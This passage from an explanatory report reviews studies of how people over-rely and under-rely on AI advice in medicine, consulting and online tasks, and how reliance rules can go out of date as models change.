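If a written reliance rule raised compliance by 8.1 points, the gain in the example would be 0.3 × 0.081 × 0.2, or about half a correct decision per hundred cases. A reminder would raise the gain to a little under one. But reliance rules are only loosely comparable to clinical guidelines. A doctor following a guideline to give every diabetic patient a yearly blood test, for example, knows which patients have diabetes, while it can be much harder to tell whether a reliance rule applies. However, a radiologist may use the same AI system dozens of times a day, which gives them many more chances to learn its rules.

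### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Users don't have to remember a disclaimer that appears under every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared such a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful.

They recruited 400 people online. Each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar and how many jellybeans in another. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice wrong as often as right. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw one of these versions:

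- Disclaimer: the advice ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and a warning that the model might not know the full context.
- Highlighting: words that the model had been less sure of appeared in pink or red.
- Implicit answer: the model argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out.

The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's:

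| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Did not switch when it was wrong | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced over-reliance, but people who saw them seemed to follow right advice less often, though that difference could be due to chance. A warning that makes people more suspicious in general does more harm the more often the AI is right. When right and wrong advice are equally common, highlighting raises the share of good choices (following right advice or rejecting wrong advice) only from 55% to 57%. If the AI were right nine times in ten and people behaved the same way, highlighting would lower that share from 64% to 53%.

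Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice, and only on the logic questions, not the jars (p = 0.04). With three interventions and two tasks, there is roughly a one in four chance of at least one significant result even if none of the interventions works, so this result needs to be replicated. None of the interventions significantly changed accuracy on either task.

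It is also unclear how the disclaimer could have helped. It told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. People who saw the disclaimer also spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last in long-term use, because people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

A disclaimer's basic weakness is that it doesn't help people recognise a bad answer. Highlighting is meant to, but the colours showed which words the model had rated as improbable. A model can give a low probability to the wording of a true statement and a high probability to that of a false one. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain" but not how the researchers had measured uncertainty. They couldn't rely on their own sense of certainty either. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they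 had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice (p = 0.02).

### Recognising a wrong answer

A rule about relying on AI in a particular group of cases is useful mainly if people don't notice the AI's errors without it. Studies of nurses and radiologists suggest that they often don't, even in cases they would have judged correctly without the AI.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested an early-warning system for intensive care. They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses review ten past cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes.

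The researchers summarised the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Compared with working without AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The decline can exceed 100% because it measures the change in the gap between participants' concern about emergencies and their concern about other cases. If nurses working alone rate emergencies four points higher than other cases, a 100% decline means they rate both the same, and a 120% decline means they rate emergencies 0.8 points lower.

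Participants had handled these cases easily without AI, so they had the knowledge to correct the system. Further analysis suggested they didn't reliably recognise which predictions were right. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how people thought about the patient. They don't blame laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the work to the AI.

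These figures describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't measure how much harm the system would do on an ordinary shift. Nearly all of the participants were students. The experiment also measured concern about past patients, which is quite different from how well a nurse recovers once a real patient is getting worse. The researchers want organisations to test recovery too, and to report results separately for cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, because an average can hide rare disasters.

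Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so a real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to notice.

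Nobody in either experiment had a rule about where the AI was weak. A good rule could have helped a lot, because people did far better without the AI on the cases it got wrong. But the rule would have had to describe those cases so that a nurse or radiologist could recognise them before the AI's answer influenced their judgment.

### Training people to use AI

Employers often respond to over-reliance on AI with training. Neither of the two experiments sometimes cited against this training quite shows that it fails or backfires.

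*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave 373 of them a business case chosen because GPT-4 could not do it well. The consultants had to use interviews and a spreadsheet to recommend which of a company's three brands its chief executive should invest in. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and others used GPT-4 after receiving an overview of prompt engineering, which is how to word requests to get better results from a model.

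| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rating for coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with access to GPT-4 were clearly less likely to be right, but the evidence that the overview made this worse is weaker. With GPT-4, 71% were right without the overview and 60% with it, a difference that may be chance (p = 0.08 in a simple test). If the effect is real, the table suggests how it could happen. Consultants with the overview finished sooner and wrote more coherent memos, but more of those memos recommended the wrong brand.

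The other 385 consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as thinking up a new shoe and writing a press release for it. The overview seems to have helped on these tasks. The average quality score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the overview. The two results are consistent if the overview made people use the model more, or use more of what it wrote, since this would help where the model was good and hurt where it was bad. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the overview would have changed how much people relied on the AI without improving their ability to tell when they should.

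The consultants' main difficulty was recognising that the model would handle this task badly. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute points out that professionals have no obvious signal of which tasks those are. Lessons in prompting don't provide one. Current models may well solve this business case, but people would still need warnings about different tasks.

The other experiment is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, with the option of consulting recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to correct recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which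 the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

Doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors who received some faulty ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The 73.3% average includes three cases with correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the doctors with faulty advice would have scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the other group.

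Doctors in the trial were still vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course that included lessons in critical evaluation. But every doctor took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with working alone, so part of the difference could be due to losing useful help rather than being misled.

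*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a related trial that did include a group without AI. Among 58 doctors with similar training, those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Trained doctors therefore missed some of the benefit of good advice in this trial and accepted planted errors in the other. Telling them to trust AI more, or less, would have fixed one problem but risked worsening the other.

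### Marking the doubtful cases

In a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 doctors trained to use AI to diagnose six cases with or without extra help recognising errors. Both groups could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors inserted deliberately.

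The guidance showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For each case, it also showed an accuracy rating for the recommendation and a traffic-light-style signal, which the researchers calculated by averaging the results of three language models from different families. Doctors with this guidance scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

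This is the best result in favour of guidance for professionals. Both groups had AI training, so the difference is due to the guidance. The score includes the three cases with correct recommendations, so it already accounts for any harm from doubting them needlessly. The software also checked each case against a description of the AI's weak spots, so the doctors didn't have to remember the description or decide whether a case fitted it.

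The trial didn't test the two parts separately. The signal probably accounted for most of the benefit, since a benchmark score is the same for every case and can't help a doctor tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The signal works only if the other models detect the error. They may be better at detecting a mistake that a researcher has planted than one that language models tend to share, in which case the signal could be green when the doctor most needs a warning. The confidence interval also includes a very small benefit.

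### Knowing the AI is better and overruling it

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a prostate cancer study, comes closest to isolating a refusal to act on advice. Eight practising radiologists read MRI scans with help from an AI system that was more accurate than they were. For each of the first 75 scans, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

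At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a page showing their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy after seeing the AI's answer. It also showed how many times they had changed their minds and how often this had been a mistake. They had to answer a question about the figures before going on. They then read 100 scans, 50 of which they had seen before, this time with the AI's answer on the screen from the start.

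The practical message of such figures is that following the AI more often would help. Because it applies to every scan, nobody has to recognise a special kind of case. On the 50 scans that appeared both times, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Cancers found | Other patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% | 81.2% | 53.7% |
| With AI, before the feedback | 65.7% | 85.9% | 56.2% |
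| With AI, after the feedback | 64.7% | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| AI alone | 70.0% | 93.8% | 58.8% |

None of the differences between the two rounds with AI was statistically significant. The study included so few radiologists that it could have missed a modest benefit, but it found no sign of a large one.

The radiologists followed the AI slightly more in the later round. Their final decision agreed with it on 78.4% of scans, up from 75.5%, though half of the later scans were new. In the earlier round, they changed their minds on only a fifth of the scans where they and the AI disagreed. When they overruled the AI, they were right 44% of the time in the earlier round and 35% of the time in the later one.

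Chen and colleagues suggest that radiologists are cautious about missing cancer and prefer to send doubtful cases for a biopsy. That would explain why they cleared fewer healthy patients than the AI did, but not why they also found fewer cancers. They may have had a better reason to ignore the feedback. One radiologist's page showed 66.7% accuracy when working alone, 69.3% with the AI, and 69.3% for the AI itself, so the radiologist had no reason to think, from that page, that deferring more often would make any difference.

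The figures were also averages, so radiologists learned how often the AI beat them but not on which scans. That gave no guidance to anyone who wanted to do better than the AI. The study also made two changes at once, giving radiologists the figures and showing them the AI's answer first. If the results had improved, the researchers couldn't have said which change was responsible.

### When distrust spreads between tasks

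People may also ignore an AI's good advice because they have seen it fail at something else. A reliance rule that warns about one group of cases might therefore put users off the AI altogether.

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 611 online participants. Each participant played a farmer who had to use the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. For one crop, they got a hint to concentrate on the wind and ignore the temperature, which made the task fairly easy. They got no hint for the other crop.

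Participants first saw the AI's predictions and errors for both crops over 20 rounds. They then practised for ten rounds, seeing the right answers each time, and played ten more for a bonus. In the bonus rounds, they chose separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's.

If people judge the AI separately on each crop, its record on one shouldn't affect whether they use it for the other. In every row of the table, the AI made the best possible predictions for the crop named in the first column. The columns on the right show how often people used those predictions.

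| Crop | Random variation in water needs | AI also good on the other crop | AI poor on the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Small but constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easier | Rare but large | 52% | 41% |
| Harder | Small but constant | 78% | 73% |
| Harder | Rare but large | 71% | 82% |

When the AI made errors on the harder crop, participants used it 11 points less for the easier one in both settings. This was a mistake, because the AI's predictions were off by about 2.5 to 3 units and the participants' own by more than 8. When the AI made errors on the easier crop, its use for the harder one fell by 5 points in one setting, which was not significant. In the other setting it rose by a significant 11 points, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps the AI's poor record on the easier crop made its good record on the harder one stand out.

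The second row is the most informative about why people ignored the AI. Whether or not the AI failed on the other crop, those participants were about as confident in its predictions for the easier crop and estimated its accuracy about equally well. But when it did fail, they found it less reliable and trustworthy in general, and used it less. They apparently knew that the AI was good at the task and still chose not to rely on it.

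Suppose a reliance rule had the same effect in the example with 100 cases, so that users rejected the AI on an extra 11% of the 70 cases outside the region. They would lose about 1.8 correct decisions, more than half of what the rule gains if people follow it half the time. Even an accurate rule could therefore have little net benefit.

This is only an illustration, since Erlei and colleagues gave no written warning and participants learned about the errors by seeing them. The two tasks were also very similar, which may have made it easier for an opinion about one to affect the other. Cabrera and colleagues suspected the opposite effect, that describing an AI's weak spots makes people trust it more elsewhere. Nobody has settled which effect is more common, so anyone testing a rule should measure reliance both inside and outside the region.

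### Specific advice, feedback and timing

The table sets the interventions side by side.

| Intervention | Obstacle it mainly addresses | Differs from case to case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Forgetting | No | Better reliance on logic questions, no improvement on estimates |
| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | Recognising errors | Yes, but marks words instead of wrong claims | Less over-reliance on logic questions, no overall improvement |
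| Prompting overview (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*) | None; it taught people how to use the model | No | Better on tasks that suited the model, possibly worse on one that didn't |
| Personal accuracy figures (Chen and colleagues) | Deciding against the AI | No | No significant change |
| Accuracy rating and coloured signal (Qazi and colleagues) | Recognising errors | Yes | 7.6 points higher |

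Advice about the specific case has worked more often than general advice. Apart from the coloured signal, the main success is the onboarding experiment with photographs of traffic lights, which taught people about particular kinds of image. General advice did little for the radiologists, and the disclaimer's one success may have been luck. But specific advice can fail too. Showing people the relevant rule on exam questions didn't raise their scores, because many of them had no better answer than the AI's. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues probably had a better answer at least some of the time, since they could have diagnosed many of the patients themselves.

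Feedback on examples seems less decisive. Learners in the successful onboarding experiment got feedback on each practice image, while the radiologists saw only totals. Showing the radiologists the scans on which they had wrongly overruled the AI would have been more useful, because they could have looked for a pattern. But the farmers in Erlei and colleagues' experiment had ten rounds of feedback and still misjudged when to use the AI, while the doctors who saw the coloured signal improved without a record of their past mistakes. Feedback may help people learn where an AI goes wrong, but it matters less when software flags the doubtful cases.

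When guidance appears and how often it appears both matter. The coloured signal appeared with the recommendation, while the consultants' overview and the doctors' course came beforehand. Reminders also did better than educational materials in the research on clinical guidelines. These are reasons to put a rule on the screen at the moment of decision. But the disclaimer was on the screen too, and people will stop noticing a message that appears with every answer. They should keep noticing it for longer if it appears only in doubtful cases and isn't often wrong.

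How much people defer to an AI also depends on whether they see its answer before forming their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The radiologists who read prostate scans also followed the AI a little more when they saw its answer from the start, but by then they had also received feedback.

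Deferring to the AI more often would have helped those radiologists, because the AI was better than they were, but it would have hurt the ones who were given wrong AI suggestions when rating mammograms. An instruction to "decide first, then look at the AI's answer" therefore suits work where the AI is often wrong and its users can tell. Where the AI is usually better than its users, the same instruction may lead them to keep their own wrong answers. The radiologists in the first group kept their own answers on four-fifths of the scans where the AI disagreed with them, and were wrong more often than right when they did.

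## Whether the rules stay correct as AI systems change

Even a correct rule that everyone follows can become wrong if the AI system later changes. An update can make a system more accurate overall and still harm its users by introducing mistakes where they had learned to trust it.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

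Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old system makes 50 errors, all about younger patients. The doctor checks its predictions for younger patients and corrects 40 of the errors, which leaves 10 wrong decisions. The new system makes only 20 errors, but they are all about elderly patients and the doctor accepts every one. The doctor now makes twice as many wrong decisions, even though the system makes fewer than half as many errors. The update would have helped if the doctor had been correcting fewer than 30 of the old errors, so it does the most harm to users who had learned the old system's weaknesses well.

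### The experiment on updates

Bansal and colleagues tested this with the assembly-line game in which workers learned when to accept advice from an AI called Marvin. Each worker judged 150 objects. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects Marvin had got right before.

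Workers did better after an update that only removed errors from Marvin, the AI system they used. After an update that introduced new errors, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy, because they had to learn the system's weaknesses again.

Workers gained 4 cents for each right answer they accepted and lost 16 for each wrong one, so this could cost them most of their earnings. Over 100 objects, a worker who knew exactly where the old Marvin went wrong would accept its 80 right answers and earn 320 cents. In the worst case, all 15 of the new Marvin's errors would fall among those 80 objects, and a worker who still accepted its answers on all 80 would earn 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. Because the workers got feedback after every object, they could at least relearn quickly.

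To measure the problem, the researchers defined a compatibility score:

**compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right**

An update that introduces no new errors has a compatibility score of 1. The researchers trained simple systems on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, then replaced them with systems of the same type trained on 5,000. The replacements always predicted better, but their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new system was wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Systems trained on 200 examples are very crude, so these scores are no guide to current products.

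The score is also less useful for accurate systems. In the hospital example it is 930 ÷ 950, or 0.98, which looks harmless. The new system makes only 20 errors, all of them new, so the score could not have been lower. Counting only the elderly patients, whom the doctor trusted the system to judge, gives 380 ÷ 400, or 0.95. Bansal and colleagues have a stricter standard, under which an update must be right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. To meet it, a developer has to know what each user trusts.

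Developers can also train for compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily than old ones. In these tests, this could make an update noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted updates to individual users and got a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy on average, though the benefit varied widely. Microsoft's guidelines 14 and 18, on changing cautiously and announcing changes, address the same problem, but an announcement helps users only if it identifies what has become less reliable.

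### Rules about factual answers

Current language models differ so much that a rule written for one can be badly wrong for another. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models. One of its measures is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)**

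In late 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was 59% for OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

These figures leave out the questions a model gets right, so 59% doesn't mean that most of its answers are wrong. To see what the difference does to a rule, suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and never give partial answers:

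| | Rate of 4% | Rate of 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1.6 | 23.6 |
| Questions not attempted | 38.4 | 16.4 |
| Share of the answers given that are right | 97% | 72% |
| Answers a user must check to find one error | 38.5 | 3.5 |

"Accept the answer unless the model says it doesn't know" is a reasonable rule for everyday questions with the model that guesses less, but a poor one with the model that guesses more. Checking every answer is much more worthwhile with the model that guesses more.

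The right rule can also change within weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon arrived four weeks after Argon, and its hallucination rate was 11%. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 58 right and 5 wrong answers, compared with 48 right and 2 wrong for Argon. Carbon got more questions right, but each answer it gave was slightly more likely to be wrong. The hallucination rate also depends on the settings. Artificial Analysis reports 11% for Carbon with high reasoning effort but 4% with medium.

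The changes also don't always go in one direction. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company dropped some easy questions from the test in between, but that doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the revised version.

A year-old rule can be as outdated about which model to use as about how to use it. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had the highest overall scores when the test began in November 2025. Other models have since overtaken all three, so an employer that still told staff to use the most reliable model of 2025 would be keeping them from better ones.

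A new model can score higher overall than its predecessor but do worse on particular kinds of work. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. Users who follow a rule to check every statement in an answer could still miss such omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback from users of GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what people wanted. Someone used to giving an older model brief instructions might have to write longer ones for a more capable successor.

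### Rules about whole projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can complete freelance projects such as animations, data analyses and architectural drawings. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the main score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

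In October 2025, "Don't give whole projects to an AI agent" was a sensible rule. The index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, as The Decoder reports, or $600 each on average. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a professional if the result isn't good enough. This saves money on average if

**chance of success × price of the professional > cost of running the agent and judging its work**

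At 2.5%, the client could justify spending only $15 on the attempt. At 16.1% the limit is about $97, and at 41.3% about $248. If an attempt costs $60, the old rule was right in October 2025, and by the following July it was wrong only for clients with the best model. The next two models, at 8.3% and 6.3%, would have justified spending only about $50 and $38.

A rule to inspect the work before accepting it has held up better, because even the best agent falls short on nearly six projects in ten. The calculation also assumes that the client can recognise good work, which is hard with, say, a structural drawing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects on the index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score doesn't mean an agent could do a freelancer's whole job. The figures are a reason to rewrite rules about discrete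 projects, but they don't show who should agree the brief with a customer or decide which projects are worth doing.

### When the AI is better in every region

Each region adds p × c × (h − a) to a rule's gain, where h is the person's accuracy in that region and a is the AI's. If the AI is more accurate than the person in every region that anyone can describe, h − a is always negative, and no rule for overriding the AI can raise accuracy.

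In the earlier example with 100 cases, the person was right on 21 of the 30 night-time images and the AI on 15. A rule to ignore the AI at night therefore added six right decisions compared with following it. Suppose an update brings the AI up to 24. The same rule now loses three right decisions, and the more faithfully people follow it, the more of them they lose. Workflow rules are especially risky because they are designed to bring compliance close to 100%. Software that hands every night-time image to a person will keep applying the outdated rule until somebody changes it.

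People may still be able to improve on the AI in individual cases, by noticing something about a patient that no written rule would have mentioned. Researchers call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may reliably predict that someone goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg can make a better prediction for this week.

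Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly what has to happen for a person and an AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the person judges the case, sees the AI's answer and then decides. The simplest version assumes that when the two agree, their shared answer is final. Only disagreements can then make a difference:

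**gain over the AI alone = wrong AI answers that the person overrules − right AI answers that the person overrules**

**gain over the person alone = wrong human answers that the person gives up − right human answers that the person gives up**

Complementary performance requires both to be positive, conditions that Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person. If people sometimes reject an answer on which they and the AI agree, the conditions must account for the errors this adds or removes.

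The conditions are closer to bookkeeping than to advice, since they define success without explaining how to achieve it. Their value is in showing what to count. The researchers counted these outcomes in seven sets of clinical data:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Wrong AI answers overruled | Right AI answers overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
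| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The teams achieved complementary performance in the last three, where people alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four the AI was better, and people overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

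Their own counts suggest a different explanation. In all four studies, people who started with a wrong answer and then saw a right one from the AI kept their own 59% to 84% of the time. They were too willing to overrule the AI rather than too reluctant. The ulcerative colitis doctors also kept their wrong answers 66% of the time, but they still beat the AI because it was less accurate and gave them fewer right answers to overrule. As an AI improves, people have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject, so a habit of overruling it that helps with one version can hurt with the next.

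People can make up for this only by being better at telling when they are right. If the AI is right five times as often as the person when they disagree, the person must be more than five times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. The MRI readers kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones, so they were only slightly more likely to keep a right answer.

People may still be able to improve on a more accurate AI. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and in all seven, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. In the earlier study by Cabitza and colleagues, people who saw an MRI scan and the AI's answer together scored 84%, above the AI's 80%. Campagner and colleagues nonetheless suggest making people commit to an answer first to keep them engaged, but this wasn't enough for people to improve on the AI in the four studies where it was more accurate.

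### Reasons for human judgement that remain

Even if nobody can raise accuracy by overruling the AI, a less accurate person can still make better decisions if their errors are less harmful. Suppose that on 100 scans the AI misses three bleeds and raises two false alarms, while a radiologist misses one bleed and raises nine false alarms. The AI is right on 95 scans and the radiologist on 90. But the radiologist misses two fewer bleeds and raises seven more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Adjusting the AI's threshold might achieve the same thing, so a hospital should try that before writing a rule.

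Accountability is another reason, but it doesn't necessarily require a person to decide each case. If officials do best by always accepting the AI's answer, it makes more sense to hold someone responsible for choosing the system, testing it and switching it off when it fails. This is close to Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight. There is also still a case for having an official who can hear the people affected, even if that official's interventions occasionally make decisions less accurate by the system's own measure.

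Organisations also need independent human judgements to find out whether the AI is still better. A hospital could have radiologists read a small random sample of scans without the AI, then compare both sets of answers with later findings. It could still use the AI's answers for treatment, so the exercise would take time without reducing accuracy. The radiologists would also get some practice at working alone.

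### Keeping rules up to date

The easiest remedy is to set a review date, which at least makes someone look at the rule again. But review dates rarely match when systems change. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon within seven weeks in autumn 2026, so several versions could come out between annual reviews. A review can also leave old material in place, like the ChatGPT-3.5 example in the Canadian government's guide.

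Tying a rule to a version solves the timing problem, because the rule lapses as soon as the system changes. The rule should also name the settings, as Carbon's two hallucination rates show. This approach works well for a hospital that decides when to install new software, but less well for an online chatbot, because the supplier may change the model without the user noticing. The organisation also needs a default for when a rule lapses, such as checking a sample of the answers that staff used to accept.

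Of these remedies, only local testing before each update shows whether the old rule still holds. Suppliers' figures can't replace it, because an employer needs to know the hallucination rate on its own questions. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune (2026), while Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own test. Both may have measured correctly, since the rate depends heavily on the questions and on what counts as a hallucination.

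Checking an old rule takes much less data than discovering a new one. Suppose the doctor's hospital had tested the new system on past elderly patients whose outcomes it knew. The new system was wrong on 20 in 400, or 5%, so a random sample of 59 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one error. Any error would have been a warning, because the old system had made none in this group. To have the same 95% chance of detecting an error rate of 1%, the hospital would need 299 patients. Learning a rule from scratch for a very accurate system can take tens of thousands of cases, as in the earlier calculation.

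But a test of the old rule covers only the regions in that rule, and the new system may have developed a weakness elsewhere. The cases can also change while the system stays the same, as when the toxicity classifier moved from Wikipedia to Reddit comments, so an unchanged version number doesn't guarantee that the rule still holds. Regularly sampling real cases would help with both problems, and Campagner and colleagues recommend monitoring how often people and the AI disagree and which of them is right.

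General principles last longest because they depend less on the system. The Canadian rule against using content whose quality you can't confirm depends on what the user can check, which an update doesn't change. In the formula, an update changes *a* immediately, while *h* and the mix of cases usually change more slowly. Rules based on people's own abilities should therefore outlast rules based on the AI's weaknesses, but they can still go out of date. For example, advice to decide before looking at the AI's answer becomes less useful as the AI overtakes its users.

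Principles stay correct for longer than claims about particular systems, but they give less direction. The doctor in the hospital example could have followed the Canadian rule and still not known that elderly patients were now the ones to check. An organisation could combine the two by keeping its principles in a permanent policy and its claims about particular systems in a separate list, which would give the version, settings and date of the last local test for each claim. Staff would then know which instructions to stop following when the software changes.
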